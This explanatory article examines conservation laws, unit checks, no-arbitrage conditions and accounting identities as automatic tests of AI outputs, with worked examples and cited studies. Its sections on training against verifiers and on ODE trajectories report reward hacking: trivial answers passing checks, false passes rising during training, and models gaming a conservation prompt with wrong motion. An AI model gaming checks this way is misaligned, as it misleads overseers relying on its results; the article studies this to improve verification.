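# Conservation laws, unit checks, no-arbitrage conditions and accounting identities as tests of AI outputs

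## What a consistency check is and what passing one shows

A consistency law is a relation that every correct answer in a field must satisfy. For example, the total energy of an isolated physical system stays constant, and in any correct set of company accounts, assets equal liabilities plus equity (the owners' share). A consistency check is a program that tests whether an output satisfies such a law, without needing the right answer. Engineers and bookkeepers ran similar checks on instruments and on each other's work long before language models existed. These checks are attractive for AI as a way to find its mistakes. *Automation and Validation*, a post on the website of the mathematician John D. Cook, points out that an AI that gets 90% of its work right could be very valuable if someone had a way to identify the other 10%, but that this is tricky because the output is plausible by construction.

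Science and finance supply four families of such laws. A conservation law says that some total, such as energy, momentum or mass, is the same before and after a process. Suppose a model outputs that a 2 kg ball, dropped from rest at a height of 5 metres, hits the ground at 12 metres per second. A program can calculate that the ball started with 98 joules of energy and ended with 144. Air resistance could only have taken energy away, so the answer is wrong. Unit checks use the rule that both sides of an equation must have the same units. A formula that gives distance as speed divided by time fails this check because its result is in metres per second squared. A no-arbitrage condition requires that a set of prices offer nobody a riskless profit. Suppose a model gives rates of 1.10 dollars to the euro, 150 yen to the dollar and 170 yen to the euro. A trader with 1.10 dollars could buy a euro,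 change it into 170 yen and change the yen into 1.13 dollars, so at least one of the three rates must be wrong. Accounting identities are equations that hold in any correct set of books, and the best known is assets = liabilities + equity.

These tests take little computation, often just a few additions, and nobody has to supply the answer. A verifier is any automatic procedure that accepts, rejects or scores a model's output. Most verifiers for language models need something that a person prepared for the particular problem. In *Checking the Checkers*, a survey of 58 studies, Gupta and Joshi (2026) describe the usual arrangement as an answer key or a suite of unit tests (small programs that run a piece of code and compare the result with the expected one). The balance-sheet identity needs no such preparation because it applies to every balance sheet.

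These laws are necessary but not sufficient conditions for a right answer, so a wrong answer can pass. If the model's answer has the ball landing at 9.9 metres per second after falling for three seconds, the energy is right but the time is three times too long. A balance sheet with every figure doubled still balances. *Automation and Validation* contrasts consistency checks with certificates and formal proofs. A certificate settles whether an answer is correct, as when someone substitutes a claimed solution back into its equation. A computer checks every step of a formal proof written in a language such as Lean. Even a proof covers only the statement being proved. The post describes collision-avoidance software for drones whose formal guarantee held only if two objects flew at precisely constant velocity and precisely the same altitude. Similarly, a failed consistency check proves an error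 only where the law applies.

### Errors that leave no trace

For linear laws there is an exact account of which errors get through. Write the output as a list of n numbers. Under a linear law, some weighted sum of these numbers equals a fixed value, so a set of such laws is a matrix equation Ax = b, with one row of A for each law and x for the correct values. A model that makes an error e outputs x + e. The residual is the amount by which an output violates the laws, and here it comes to

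A(x + e) − b = (Ax − b) + Ae = Ae,

because Ax = b. The right answer has dropped out. A program can compute the residual from the output alone, and yet the result depends only on the error.

An error e is invisible if it leaves the residual at zero, which here means Ae = 0. Let r be the rank of A, the number of laws left after dropping any that follow from the others. By the rank-nullity theorem, the solutions of Ae = 0 form a space of dimension n − r, so the output can be wrong by any amount in n − r independent directions without changing the residual.

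A company has assets of 100, liabilities of 60 and equity of 40, in millions of dollars. These numbers must satisfy one equation, assets − liabilities − equity = 0, so they can be wrong in two independent ways and still balance. A model can change assets and liabilities by the same amount. If it counts a loan of 10 twice, for example, it reports 110, 70 and 40. It can also shift money between liabilities and equity, reporting 100, 70 and 30. Every error in these numbers that the check misses is a combination of those two, and an error in only one number always breaks the equation.

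How often such errors occur can't be inferred from the number of directions. Real errors have more structure than random amounts added independently to each figure, which would almost never cancel exactly, so the check would catch nearly all of them. A model that overlooks a transaction leaves out both of its entries, and the books still balance. Worse, a model may calculate equity by subtracting liabilities from assets, which makes the residual zero whatever went wrong earlier. The catch rate, meaning the share of wrong outputs that a check rejects, must therefore be measured, as researchers have done for accounting rules. This requires ground truth, the independently known right answers for a sample of outputs.

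Many laws are nonlinear, such as the dependence of kinetic energy on the square of speed. For small errors the same algebra holds approximately, with the partial derivatives of the laws in place of A. Some no-arbitrage conditions are inequalities, which are weaker checks still because they miss any error that leaves the prices satisfying the inequality.

### Faulty meters in chemical plants

Chemical engineers have used this algebra since the 1960s to find broken instruments. Tamhane and Mah (1985), in *Data Reconciliation and Gross Error Detection in Chemical Process Networks*, reviewed the methods for statisticians. A plant is a network of reactors, tanks and distillation columns connected by pipes, many of which have meters. When the plant runs steadily, as much mass flows into each unit as flows out, so each unit gives one linear law, with a coefficient of +1 for each pipe leading in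 and −1 for each pipe leading out. Real readings never balance exactly, so engineers look for the smallest adjustments that would make them balance, giving more weight to the more precise meters. They treat a large adjustment as a sign of a "gross error", which means a miscalibrated or broken meter, or a leak.

The theory also identifies faults that nobody can find this way, and unmetered pipes are one reason they go undetected. An engineer can eliminate an unmetered pipe by treating the units at its two ends as a single larger unit, but this reduces the number of balances. In one of Tamhane and Mah's examples, a network with ten metered and six unmetered flows starts with ten balances and ends with five. By the rule above, that leaves 10 − 5 = 5 invisible directions among the metered flows, and one of them is a fault in a single meter. After the units are merged, that meter's pipe runs from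 the enlarged unit back to itself, so its reading appears in no balance and could be off by any amount without being detected.

Other faults can be detected but not located. If two meters have proportional columns in the matrix, they always get the same score. In an ammonia plant example, this happened to two hydrogen meters, one on the feed and one on the gas leaving the separator. The overall test statistic was 15.78, which clearly indicated a fault. Discarding either reading lowered it to 0.29, so the balances could not show which meter was wrong. But discarding the separator reading made the reconstructed hydrogen flows negative in five pipes, which is physically impossible, so the feed meter was more likely to be faulty.

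Two faults can also nearly cancel, so that a balance misses both. Tamhane and Mah work through a unit with two pipes in and two out, where one inlet meter and one outlet meter both seem to read high, by roughly 0.17 on a reading of 4.79 and 0.21 on a reading of 1.23. The surplus coming in nearly matches the surplus going out. The total mass balance gives a score of only 0.625, and separate balances for the three chemicals in the stream score at most 1.26, so none of them reveals the faults. The two bad meters stand out only in a test that combines the three balances and accounts for the precision of each meter, with scores of 2.73 and −2.62 against a limit of 2.49.

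All of this depends on redundancy, which means having more readings than are needed to calculate the flows. *Flow Fusion, Exploiting Measurement Redundancy for Smarter Allocation* (2024), on industrial metering, still lists redundancy as a requirement of every method of finding gross errors. Checking a language model's output requires it too. If the model gives only a profit figure, a program has nothing to compare it with. If the model also gives revenue and costs, the program can test whether profit equals revenue minus costs, at least when the model did not get the profit figure by doing that subtraction.

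### Tolerance and false alarms

Correct outputs rarely satisfy a law to the last digit, so a check needs a tolerance, the largest residual it accepts. Rounding alone can make a tolerance necessary. For example, assets of 101.2 million, liabilities of 60.6 million and equity of 40.6 million balance, but rounded to whole millions they become 101, 61 and 41, which leaves a residual of −1. A check with zero tolerance would reject this correct balance sheet, raising the false alarm rate, the share of correct outputs that a check rejects.

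Widening the tolerance lowers both the false alarm rate and the catch rate, though invisible errors pass at any tolerance. Suppose the residuals of correct outputs follow a bell curve around zero with standard deviation σ, and some error shifts the residual by 3σ. A tolerance of 1.96σ rejects 5% of correct outputs and catches 85% of these errors. A tolerance of 3σ cuts false alarms to 0.3% but catches only half of these errors.

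Running many checks at once makes it harder to limit both false alarms and missed errors. Four independent tests with a 5% false alarm rate each would raise at least one false alarm about 19% of the time. Tamhane and Mah hold the rate for the whole plant at 5%, which raises their limit for four meters from 1.96 to 2.49. Similarly, when someone applies dozens of accounting rules to one set of accounts, keeping the overall false alarm rate low means missing more errors.

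Some false alarms have nothing to do with tolerance. A steady-state mass balance fails while a tank is filling, even if every meter is right, and Tamhane and Mah note that an imbalance not explained by meter error may come from a leak or a misspecified equation. A program also has to read the numbers correctly before it can test them. Gupta and Joshi cite an audit of programs that grade mathematical answers, in which four configurations accepted between 53.8% and 95.2% of answers mathematically identical to the reference. Spaces and punctuation caused most of the failures in one configuration. Those programs compare answers with a key, but a consistency check has to extract figures from text in much the same way.

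### What a pass is worth

Let p be the share of a model's outputs that are correct, and m the share of its errors that the check misses (one minus the catch rate). Assume for now that there are no false alarms. Then a share p of all outputs is correct and passes, while a further (1 − p)m is wrong and passes, so

P(correct given pass) = p / (p + (1 − p)m).

With p = 0.7 and m = 0.47, 700 of 1,000 outputs are correct and pass, and 141 of the 300 wrong ones also pass. The fraction of passing outputs that are correct is therefore 700/841, or 0.83. The check removes more than half of the errors, but about one in six passing outputs is still wrong.

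A pass multiplies the odds that an answer is correct by 1/m, here about 2.1. The resulting probability depends heavily on how often the model is right to begin with. If a model is right only 20% of the time, an answer that passes the same check is correct 35% of the time. *Mining or Synthesis?* (2026), a paper on training models in mathematical reasoning, derives the complementary formula for the chance that an accepted answer is wrong, and shows that this chance rises steadily as the model's ability falls.

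That comparison generously holds m fixed. Zhou, Xu and colleagues (2025), in *Variation in Verification*, had language models judge each other's answers on 12 benchmarks and found that the errors of strong models are harder to detect than those of weak ones. According to Gupta and Joshi, the catch rate in that work fell from 0.68 to 0.17 as the answering model got stronger. If a model is right 90% of the time and a check catches 17% of its errors, a pass raises confidence only from 0.90 to 0.92. The judges in that experiment were language models, so the figures do not carry over to checks based on physical laws or bookkeeping, but the trend plausibly does. A better model presumably makes fewer arithmetic slips, which a balance catches, so a larger share of its remaining errors would be misreadings of the problem, which can still balance.

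A natural response to a failed check is to keep drawing answers until one passes. This makes a pass more likely, but it doesn't make a passing answer more likely to be correct. Let s = p + (1 − p)m be the chance that a single draw passes. If the draws are independent, the chance that the first pass comes on draw k is (1 − s)^(k−1) × s, and the chance that it comes on draw k and is correct is (1 − s)^(k−1) × p. The first passing answer is therefore correct with probability p/s for every k, the same 0.83 as before. Iyengar (2026), in *Sample, Mix, or Verify?*, proves the corresponding result for a system that draws N answers and picks at random among those that pass. Its chance of returning a correct answer is (p/s)(1 − (1 − s)^N), where only the second factor grows with N. In the running example s is 0.841, so three draws produce at least one pass 99.6% of the time, but the chance that a passing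 answer is correct is still 0.83.

Stroebl, Kapoor and Narayanan (2024), in *The Limits of Inference Scaling Through Resampling*, concluded that when unit tests are used to check computer code, a weak model with unlimited retries can still do worse than a strong model with a single attempt. They also found that when wrong answers are penalized, the best number of attempts is often below ten. Part of the reason is that tasks which take many attempts tend to be hard. Suppose half of the tasks are easy, with p = 0.95, and half are hard, with p = 0.45, which again averages 0.7. An answer that passes on the first draw is correct 83% of the time. One that passes only on the second draw is correct 67% of the time, because most of the tasks that reach a second draw are hard.

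Running the same program twice on the same output doesn't help, because the verdict will be identical, but checking a different law may. If a second check also misses 47% of errors, and does so independently of the first, the combined m is 0.22 and an output that passes both has a 0.91 probability of being correct. Independence is a strong assumption, however. Iyengar reports that a third of the wrong answers on one mathematics benchmark were accepted by at least six of eight language-model judges. Two accounting rules that share most of their figures probably also miss many of the same errors.

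### When the model trains on the pass signal

Unlike resampling, training changes the model. In reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards, a program rather than a person scores a model's outputs, and an algorithm adjusts the model to score higher. The term comes from *Tulu 3* (2024), a training recipe for open language models that replaced the usual reward model (a network that predicts human preferences) with a verification function. Typically, the model writes several answers to each problem, the program scores each answer 1 or 0, and the algorithm makes answers with above-average scores more likely. Researchers have tried scoring programs based on physical laws.

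A consistency check used as a training reward gives the same reward to correct answers and to wrong answers that pass. In the running example, 70% of outputs are correct at the start, 14% are wrong but pass, and 16% are wrong and fail. Suppose training eliminates the failures and leaves the rest in proportion. Accuracy rises to 0.83, the same as with resampling. But m, the share of wrong outputs that pass, rises from 0.47 to 1, so a pass carries no information. Someone who put the new accuracy and the old m into the formula would calculate a 0.91 probability that a passing output is correct, when the true probability is 0.83.

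The reward doesn't keep those proportions fixed either. If errors that pass the check are easier to produce than right answers, training can favour them. The result is reward hacking, which means scoring well on the reward without doing what its designers wanted it to measure. Trivial answers satisfy some consistency laws. Whenever b = 0 in Ax = b, an answer of all zeros satisfies the law. An empty balance sheet balances, and a simulated pendulum that never moves has constant energy.

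Egashira, Vero and colleagues (2026), in *Delay, Plateau, or Collapse*, tracked how the mix of errors changed as they trained two small models to add decimal numbers. They gave full reward to any answer within a set relative distance of the truth. Unlike a consistency check, their program had the right answer, but its tolerance also let some wrong answers pass. The share of wrong answers that earned the reward rose to nearly 1 by about step 50. After that, almost every answer scored the same, so the models had little left to learn from, and accuracy stalled below the level reached with an exact check. They then halved the accepted range so that it lay on only one side of the truth. That program accepted fewer wrong answers at the start of training but led to worse results at the end.

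This gap does not always widen. *When the Reward Suite Is Leaky* (2026) studies holes that were already in a suite of programming tests, rather than holes added by experimenters. Gupta and Joshi report that these holes inflated the training reward but did not hurt accuracy on separate problems, and that the share of false passes did not grow over 800 steps. From the 58 studies in their survey, they conclude that the damage depends less on a verifier's initial error rate than on whether the model can find the error and reproduce it. They recommend measuring a verifier's error rates on the model's own outputs at the start and end of training. For a consistency check, this requires establishing ground truth for the outputs both times.

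## Unit checks on formulas and code

Dimensional analysis tests whether the two sides of a formula represent the same kind of quantity. A dimension is a kind of quantity, such as length, and a unit is a scale for measuring it, such as the metre or the foot. A program can store a dimension as a vector of exponents for length, mass and time. Speed is length divided by time, so its vector is (1, 0, −1). Force is (1, 1, −2) and a pure number is (0, 0, 0). The international system has seven base quantities, so its vectors are longer, but the method is the same. The program adds vectors when it multiplies two quantities, subtracts them when it divides, and halves each exponent when it takes a square root. It allows a formula to add, compare or equate two terms only if their vectors are identical. Mass times acceleration has the vector (0, 1, 0) + (1, 0, −2) = (1, 1, −2), so a formula may set it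 equal to a force but not to a speed.

For small swings, the period of a pendulum (the time it takes for one full swing) is T = 2π(l/g)^(1/2), where l is the pendulum's length and g is the acceleration due to gravity, about 9.81 metres per second squared. If a model inverts the fraction, it writes T = 2π(g/l)^(1/2). The vector of g/l is (1, 0, −2) − (1, 0, 0) = (0, 0, −2), and the square root halves it to (0, 0, −1). The right side is therefore "per second" and the left side is seconds, so the program rejects the formula. But it accepts both T = (l/g)^(1/2) and T = 5(l/g)^(1/2). For a pendulum one metre long, these give 0.32 and 1.60 seconds, while the true period is 2.01 seconds.

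If T = C m^a l^b g^c, where m is the mass of the bob and C is a pure number, then matching the exponents of mass, length and time gives a = 0, b + c = 0 and −2c = 1. So b = 1/2, c = −1/2 and T = C(l/g)^(1/2). The check rules out all other formulas of this form, including any that depend on mass, but any value of C passes. C can even vary with the angle of the swing, because an angle is a ratio of two lengths and has no dimension. A unit check therefore can't show whether a model has included the correction for wide swings.

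The check also misses wrong signs, so a formula in which a dropped ball rises passes. It misses swaps between quantities of the same dimension, such as initial and final velocity. Torque and energy both have the vector (2, 1, −2), so the check allows a formula to add them, though the sum is meaningless. A model can also apply the wrong law with the right units, such as using ½mv² for the total kinetic energy of a rolling ball, which leaves out the energy of the spin. Finally, the check does not test numerical values. In the previous section, the falling ball's impact speed of 12 metres per second had the correct units, and only the energy calculation showed that it was wrong.

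### Units in programming languages

Most programming languages store a length and a mass as the same type of number and will add them without an error. A few, such as F#, let the programmer attach units to a number's type, and the compiler then checks the units in every operation. *Decidable By Construction* (Haynes, 2026) describes a compiler design that works this way. If a programmer defines momentum as a mass m in kilograms times a velocity v in metres per second, the compiler infers that the result is in kg·m/s. It accepts F − ma, where F is a force and a an acceleration, and rejects F − mv before the program runs.

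The programmer does not have to label every variable. The compiler gives each unlabelled variable a vector of unknown exponents and turns each addition, comparison or assignment into an equation. If a program computes x + vt with x in metres and t in seconds, the vector u of v must satisfy u + (0, 0, 1) = (1, 0, 0), so v is in metres per second. When the exponents are whole numbers, a theorem of Andrew Kennedy's, on which Haynes relies, shows that the compiler can find the most general solution if there is one. If the equations contradict each other, the compiler rejects the program.

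Few programmers use these features. Ore, Detweiler and Elbaum (*Lightweight Detection of Physical Unit Inconsistencies without Program Annotations*, 2017) examined 213 open-source robot systems. None used a language with built-in units, and only three used a C++ library that adds them. A checker for ordinary code therefore has to work out the units before it can test them.

### How often the checkers are right

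Ore and colleagues recorded the units of 246 quantities in the Robot Operating System, a widely used set of shared software libraries, and wrote a tool that follows these units through a program. The tool found inconsistencies in 11% of the systems it checked. One robot calculated the distance to its goal by adding metres to square metres, and its developers corrected the code as soon as the researchers asked about it. Another program added a squared force to a squared torque.

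The researchers then read the code behind every report. When all the units in an expression were known, 40 of the tool's 46 reports were real inconsistencies. The other six all came from vector products, where programmers deliberately store an area in a variable meant for a length. When some units were unknown, only 64 of 171 reports were real inconsistencies, and the false ones often came from a bare constant, such as 10000, whose unit nobody had written down. A real inconsistency isn't always a bug. When ten robotics researchers each judged eight examples, 56% of their answers were that the code was problematic and 34% were "maybe".

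These figures give the share of reports that are wrong, not the false alarm rate. The six false reports make up 13% of the high-confidence reports, but they came from 934,124 lines of code, so the rate per line is very low. Ore and colleagues could not calculate a catch rate because nobody knew how many inconsistencies the code contained.

In *Phys*, Kate, Ore and colleagues describe a later tool that also guesses units from variable names, so that a name containing "speed" counts as evidence for metres per second. In 60 files, 156 of its 190 reports were true. The older tool found only 75 inconsistencies in the same files, all of which the new tool also found. This gives a rough upper limit of 48% on the older tool's catch rate in those files. The comparison is somewhat unfair, since Kate and colleagues picked files in which their own tool had reported something. Guessing from names also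 introduced errors, for example when a program used one variable for both linear and angular velocity.

Both tools track dimensions but ignore scale, so they treat centimetres and metres as the same. *SA4U* (Taylor, Wang and colleagues, 2022) gives an example from drone code. To predict how close the drone will come to an obstacle, the program subtracts a distance in metres from one in centimetres, so the drone can fail to detect that it will pass too close. The paper's own tool records each unit's scale and frame of reference, such as whether an angle is relative to the drone or to its sensor. It found five of six known bugs and 14 new ones in two popular drone programs, and the tool from Kate and colleagues found none of the 14. Five out of six is the closest figure to a catch rate in this older work, but the sample is tiny. Tracking the extra detail also led to more mistakes, and 12 of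 the tool's 32 reports in five randomly chosen files were false.

### Tokens, prices and shares

Decentralised finance (DeFi) consists of exchanges, lenders and funds that run as programs on a blockchain. Solidity, a common language for these programs, has no units of measure, and a mistake in a formula can misprice users' assets. Trail of Bits, which audits such code for security flaws, adapts dimensional analysis from physics in *Spotting issues in DeFi with dimensional analysis* by giving each token its own dimension.

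For an exchange that holds a pool of two tokens, A and B, a unit check can treat each token as a separate unit and write dimensions as pairs of exponents. An amount of A is (1, 0), an amount of B is (0, 1), and the price of B in terms of A is (1, −1). Many pools set prices by holding constant the product k of the two amounts, which is (1, 1). Their "liquidity" is the square root of k, or (½, ½). If a programmer calculates the price as the amount of A divided by the liquidity, the result is (½, −½), the dimension of the square root of a price. In a pool with 100 A and 400 B, the liquidity is 200, so this formula gives 0.5 instead of the correct price of 100/400 = 0.25. The check also distinguishes between two plausible formulas for k. Dividing the square of the amount of A by the price gives 40,000 with the correct dimension, (1, 1), but multiplying by the price gives 2,500 with dimension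 (3, −1).

Adding an amount of token A to an amount of token B is normally an error, but some exchanges do it on purpose. In pools of "stable" tokens, which are designed to keep nearly equal values, the formula treats both tokens as having the same dimension. An auditor has to know this to avoid a false alarm. But once the auditor gives both tokens the same label, the sum will still pass the check even if one token loses most of its value.

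Trail of Bits takes its real example of a bug from an audit of a project called CAP Labs. The faulty function prices a share in a vault, a contract that pools deposits and issues shares in return. It multiplies the price of the underlying token by the number of tokens each share is worth, which it gets from a standard function called convertToAssets. Contracts store amounts as whole numbers, so if a share has 18 decimals, one full share is stored as 10^18. The CAP code gave convertToAssets the number of decimals, 18, instead of an amount, and then divided the result by 18. If each share has grown in value to 1.05 tokens, convertToAssets converts 18 into 18.9 and rounds it down to 18. Dividing by 18 then gives 1, so the price doesn't include the growth.

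The function convertToAssets expects an amount, but a count of decimals is a pure number, so a dimension check flags the call even if the auditor doesn't know what the program is for. Trail of Bits does not say whether its auditors found the bug this way. The example also shows how easily people mislabel a quantity. The company's explanation describes the expected input as an amount of assets, but in ERC-4626, the standard that defines the function, it is an amount of shares. The call is wrong under either label, but a check that used the wrong label would accept code that passed assets to the function and reject code that correctly passed shares.

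Labels in DeFi also have to record scale. In Reserve Protocol's code, the comment D27{UoA/tok} marks a price in units of account per token, multiplied by 10^27 so it can be stored as a whole number. Writing such comments by hand is slow, and Trail of Bits' *Try our new dimensional analysis Claude plugin* (2026) announced a tool that uses a language model to write them. One agent lists the base dimensions in a codebase, others label the variables, and later agents look for mismatches in sums, assignments and function calls.

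Trail of Bits tested the plugin on dimensional errors it already knew about from several unpublished audits, with ten samples per codebase. The plugin caught 93% of the errors (standard deviation 12 points), while a baseline prompt caught 50% (standard deviation 20 points). The company did not publish a false alarm rate or the number of errors in the test. The test also did not cover errors that the auditors had missed.

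The 93% also applies only to dimensional errors. The plugin's instructions, published as *Dimensional Analysis*, exclude problems such as numbers too large to store and functions that anyone can call without permission. Taylor and colleagues cite research that found unit errors made up just over 10% of bugs in drone software. If DeFi code were similar, a checker that caught 93% of unit errors would catch only about 10% of all bugs.

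### Language models' solutions and code

Language models make unit errors too. *Re4* (Cheng, Zhang and He, 2025) lists dimensional consistency among the recurring difficulties when models write programs for scientific computing. *Evaluating LLM-generated code for domain-specific languages* (2026) describes scripts that models wrote for LAMMPS, a program that simulates the motion of atoms. Several scripts set a projectile's speed to 2000, apparently in metres per second. With the chosen settings, LAMMPS reads speeds in ångströms per picosecond (1 Å/ps is 100 m/s), so the projectile would travel a hundred times too fast. The dimension is right and the script gives only a number, so a unit check can't catch the error unless the model also writes down the intended unit.

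Zi, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *Neuro-symbolic PRM*, built a unit check into a system for solving mathematics and science problems. The model must write each step as an operation on named quantities with units. A program repeats the operation and rejects the step if the number differs by more than one part in 100,000 or if the unit is wrong. In one of their examples, the task is to find the kinetic energy of a 2 kg object moving at 3 metres per second, which is 9 joules. A step that calculates the object's momentum instead, 6 kg·m/s, passes because the arithmetic and the unit are both right for momentum. Comparing the result with the unit required for the answer would catch this error, but it would not catch a step that uses the initial velocity instead of the final one, because both have the same unit.

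Such errors are easy to produce in bulk. Zi and colleagues had GPT-5.2 suggest a wrong formula or a wrong variable with the same unit, and a program then recalculated the result so that the step would pass. They used 140,000 of these steps to train a second model to recognise errors that the program accepts. Using the program alongside this model raised scores on science problems by an average of 3.6 points. They attribute much of the gain to catching mistakes in units and in the execution of steps, but the program also checks arithmetic and format, and they did not test the unit check separately.

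None of this work measures what share of the errors in a language model's physics answers or code a unit check would catch, or how many correct answers and how much correct code it would reject. *CMPhysBench* (2025), a benchmark of condensed matter physics problems, uses GPT-4o to compare each answer with the correct one and sort the errors into classes, including one for dimensional or unit errors. The size of that class would give a first estimate of the most that a unit check could catch.

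A study of this kind would also have to count mistakes in the labels. *AI Buckingham* (2026) describes a system that looks for scaling laws in experimental data and uses a language model to assign the exponents of length, mass, time and so on to each column. To catch wrong assignments, the system retrieves records of similar quantities, compares the exponents one by one and lets the model revise its assignments up to twice.

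### Equations proposed from data

Unit checks have been measured more in equation discovery, also called symbolic regression, in which a program searches for a formula that fits the data. Some methods discard any candidate whose units do not match, and others only lower its score. The check can save a great deal of searching, since most random combinations of variables have the wrong dimension. *Enhancing Symbolic Regression with Quality-Diversity and Physics-Inspired Constraints* (2025) tested a search that uses no language model on 117 known equations. The search recovered 74% of them exactly without dimensional analysis and about 84% with it.

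The gain seems to be smaller when a language model proposes the equations. The system in *Iterated Agent for Symbolic Regression* (2025) has a model explain its reasoning in words as it suggests formulas. It recovered 81.7% of the equations from noise-free data with a unit check, and results without the check differed only modestly. The researchers say this is because the model's reasoning already does most of what the check would do. In *SymbolicLM* (2026), telling a model the meaning and dimensions of each variable raised exact recovery only from 43.0% to 43.8%, although this gave the model extra information rather than checking its output. If models seldom propose formulas with mismatched units, a unit check will catch few of their errors.

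The timing of unit penalties also matters. In *LLM-Based Scientific Equation Discovery via Physics-Informed Token-Regularized Policy Optimization*, Wang, Li and colleagues (2026) train a model during the search and penalise equations with inconsistent units only once they fit the data reasonably well. They reason that an early penalty can steer the model away from a promising form that needs only a small repair.

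A wrong equation can also pass a unit check if its fitted constants are allowed to have units. Some real constants have units, such as G in Newton's law of gravitation, so a search that forbids them would miss real laws. *A Unified Data-Driven Framework for Efficient Scientific Discovery* (2025) therefore offers a setting that assigns units to the constants afterwards, to make up for any mismatch. With that setting, the upside-down pendulum formula T = c(g/l)^(1/2) passes, because giving c the unit of seconds squared makes the units on both sides agree. With c = 0.64, the formula even predicts the right period for a one-metre pendulum. For a four-metre pendulum, it predicts 1.0 second when the true period is 4.0 seconds, so data from pendulums of different lengths would expose the error that the unit check misses.

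## Conservation laws in computed motion and weather forecasts

A differential equation gives the rate at which a system changes. Solving one numerically produces a trajectory, which is a table of the system's state at a series of later times. In a closed system without friction, the energy must be the same in every row, so a program can test the trajectory without knowing the correct solution.

*When LLMs Solve ODEs* (Rushdi, 2026) examines six frontier language models that write out such trajectories themselves. An ordinary differential equation (ODE) describes quantities that vary with a single variable, here time. The models' trajectories can look plausible while violating a conservation law by orders of magnitude. Rushdi proposes two signals for detecting these errors without ground truth. The conservation residual R measures how far a quantity that should stay constant drifts along the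 trajectory. Step consistency S measures whether the trajectory follows the differential equation from one moment to the next.

Rushdi finds three kinds of failure. In catastrophic divergence, the predicted values move far from the true ones. In trivial-invariant collapse, the model conserves the quantity only trivially, for example by predicting a system that never moves. In phase drift, the predicted motion runs ahead of or behind the true motion. R detects divergence but not phase drift, and a collapsed answer also satisfies it. S is meant to detect the two failures that R does not.

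### A weight on a spring

In suitable units, the position x and velocity v of a weight on a spring obey x' = v and v' = −x, where the prime means rate of change. The energy is ½(x² + v²). If the weight starts at x = 1 with v = 0, the solution is x = cos t, v = −sin t. On a graph of v against x, the point (x, v) moves around a circle of radius 1 at one radian per unit of time.

Suppose a model outputs x = cos 1.1t and v = −sin 1.1t. The squares still add up to 1, so the energy is exactly ½ at every moment and R is zero. But the point is moving 10% too fast. By t = 10 it has turned through 11 radians instead of 10, and the model gives the position as 0.004 when the true value is −0.839. To calculate S, a program puts the output into the two equations:

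x' − v = −1.1 sin 1.1t + sin 1.1t = −0.1 sin 1.1t

v' + x = −1.1 cos 1.1t + cos 1.1t = −0.1 cos 1.1t

If S is the square root of the sum of the squares, it equals 0.1 at every moment. The output's error grows at this rate and reaches the full radian after 10 units of time.

A weight that stays at x = 1 with v = 0 also conserves energy exactly. Here x' − v = 0, but v' + x = 1, so S is 1 and the program catches the error easily. But S can't rule out a weight that stays at x = 0, or the motion x = 2 cos t, v = −2 sin t, because both satisfy the two equations. They are correct solutions for other starting points, so the program must also compare the first row with the start that the problem specifies.

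Models output rows of numbers rather than formulas, so a program has to estimate the rates of change. The simplest way is to divide the change between two rows by the time between them. The program then compares the result with the rates that the equation gives for the first row. With rows 0.1 apart, the correct solution has an S of 0.05 and the one that runs too fast has 0.115. With rows 1 apart, the figures are 0.49 and 0.56, so a tolerance only slightly higher than the correct solution needs would also accept the wrong one.

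This simple version of S also misses a case of divergence. Euler's method, the most basic way to calculate a trajectory, multiplies the current rates of change by the time step h and adds the result to the current state. For the spring, each step multiplies the energy by 1 + h². With h = 0.1, the energy is 2.7 times its correct value by t = 10 and about 21,000 times by t = 100. If a language model uses Euler's method, R detects the error, but the simple S is exactly zero because the program repeats the calculation that produced the table. A balance sheet check has the same problem when the model calculated equity by subtraction.

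A better program would start from each row, solve the equation accurately for one step and compare the result with the next row. This would also catch the runaway energy. But that program could solve the whole problem itself, so for simple equations S is probably more useful for studying language models than for checking them in everyday use.

### What the two signals achieved

Rushdi compared S with the true error using Spearman's rank correlation. This is 1 if sorting the trajectories by S also sorts them by error, and 0 if the two orders are unrelated. Within each of the six models, the correlation was between 0.77 and 0.99. Leaving out one task at a time gave values between 0.81 and 0.90, so the result doesn't depend on any single task.

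A high rank correlation means that a larger S usually goes with a larger error, but it doesn't establish what value of S should count as a failure or what share of failures the check would catch. Rushdi calculated the correlations within each model, so a tolerance that suits one model may not suit another. The right tolerance also depends on the length of the trajectory. In the spring example, an S of 0.1 leads to an error of 0.1 radians by t = 1 and 1 radian by t = 10.

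Some of the models were nearly deterministic, but others, given the same prompt repeatedly, produced answers whose errors differed by a factor of more than 1,000. If S also ranks repeated answers to the same problem correctly, a user could generate several and keep the one with the lowest S. This would be better than regenerating until an answer passes, which, as the first section showed, does not make a passing answer more likely to be correct.

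When Rushdi prompted the models to preserve the conserved quantities, some produced trajectories that did so but followed the wrong motion. Rushdi describes this as gaming in the sense of Goodhart's law, the observation that a measure stops being a good one when people aim for it. This happened with only a prompt, without any training against the check. For the spring, a model can satisfy such a prompt by choosing any angle for each row and writing down its cosine and sine, so a low R is then weaker evidence that the trajectory is right.

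Language models can also conserve a quantity without being told to. In *Text-Trained LLMs Can Zero-Shot Extrapolate PDE Dynamics* (2025), the small open model Llama-3.1-8B continued a series of temperatures along an insulated rod, whose total heat must stay constant. Its predictions conserved heat better than standard numerical solvers on a coarse grid. This is a modest achievement, because total heat would also stay constant if the heat spread twice as fast as it should, or not at all.

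### Accurate outputs that break a law

A predicted trajectory can also violate a conservation law and still be fairly accurate. In *Prediction Is Not Physics*, Bukowski, Kothari and colleagues (2026) trained a diffusion model to predict the motion of projectiles, pendulums and springs. Diffusion models generate outputs by removing noise in steps. For the pendulum, the model's mean squared error was only 0.00034, but the energy within a predicted trajectory varied 36,000 times as much as in the true motion.

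The ratio overstates the violation. The simulated pendulum conserves energy to within about a millionth of a unit, so almost any learned model would look poor by comparison. The model's energy varied by 0.023, which is around 0.2% of the range of pendulum energies in the data (about −9.8 to 4.5). A check with a tolerance of 1% of that range would accept it. But these trajectories last only one unit of time, and the errors could build up over a longer run.

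*Conservative Discrete Structure Stabilizes Autoregressive Rollouts* (2026) compares two ways of predicting how electric charges move. The first conserved total charge to within rounding error, about 10⁻¹⁴, while the second had a charge error of 0.005. With the largest networks, the second predicted the motion more accurately, both one step ahead and over a whole run, so a user who chose by charge error would have picked the less accurate model.

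Trained networks can also produce motion at the wrong speed. Yang, Malpica-Morales and colleagues (2026), in *MPINeuralODE*, trained networks on the Lotka–Volterra equations, which describe repeating cycles in predator and prey populations. A certain combination of the two populations stays constant throughout the cycle. One version of the network preserved the shape of the cycles but could go round them at the wrong rate. The paper therefore reports drift in the conserved quantity separately from prediction error on new starting points and over long runs.

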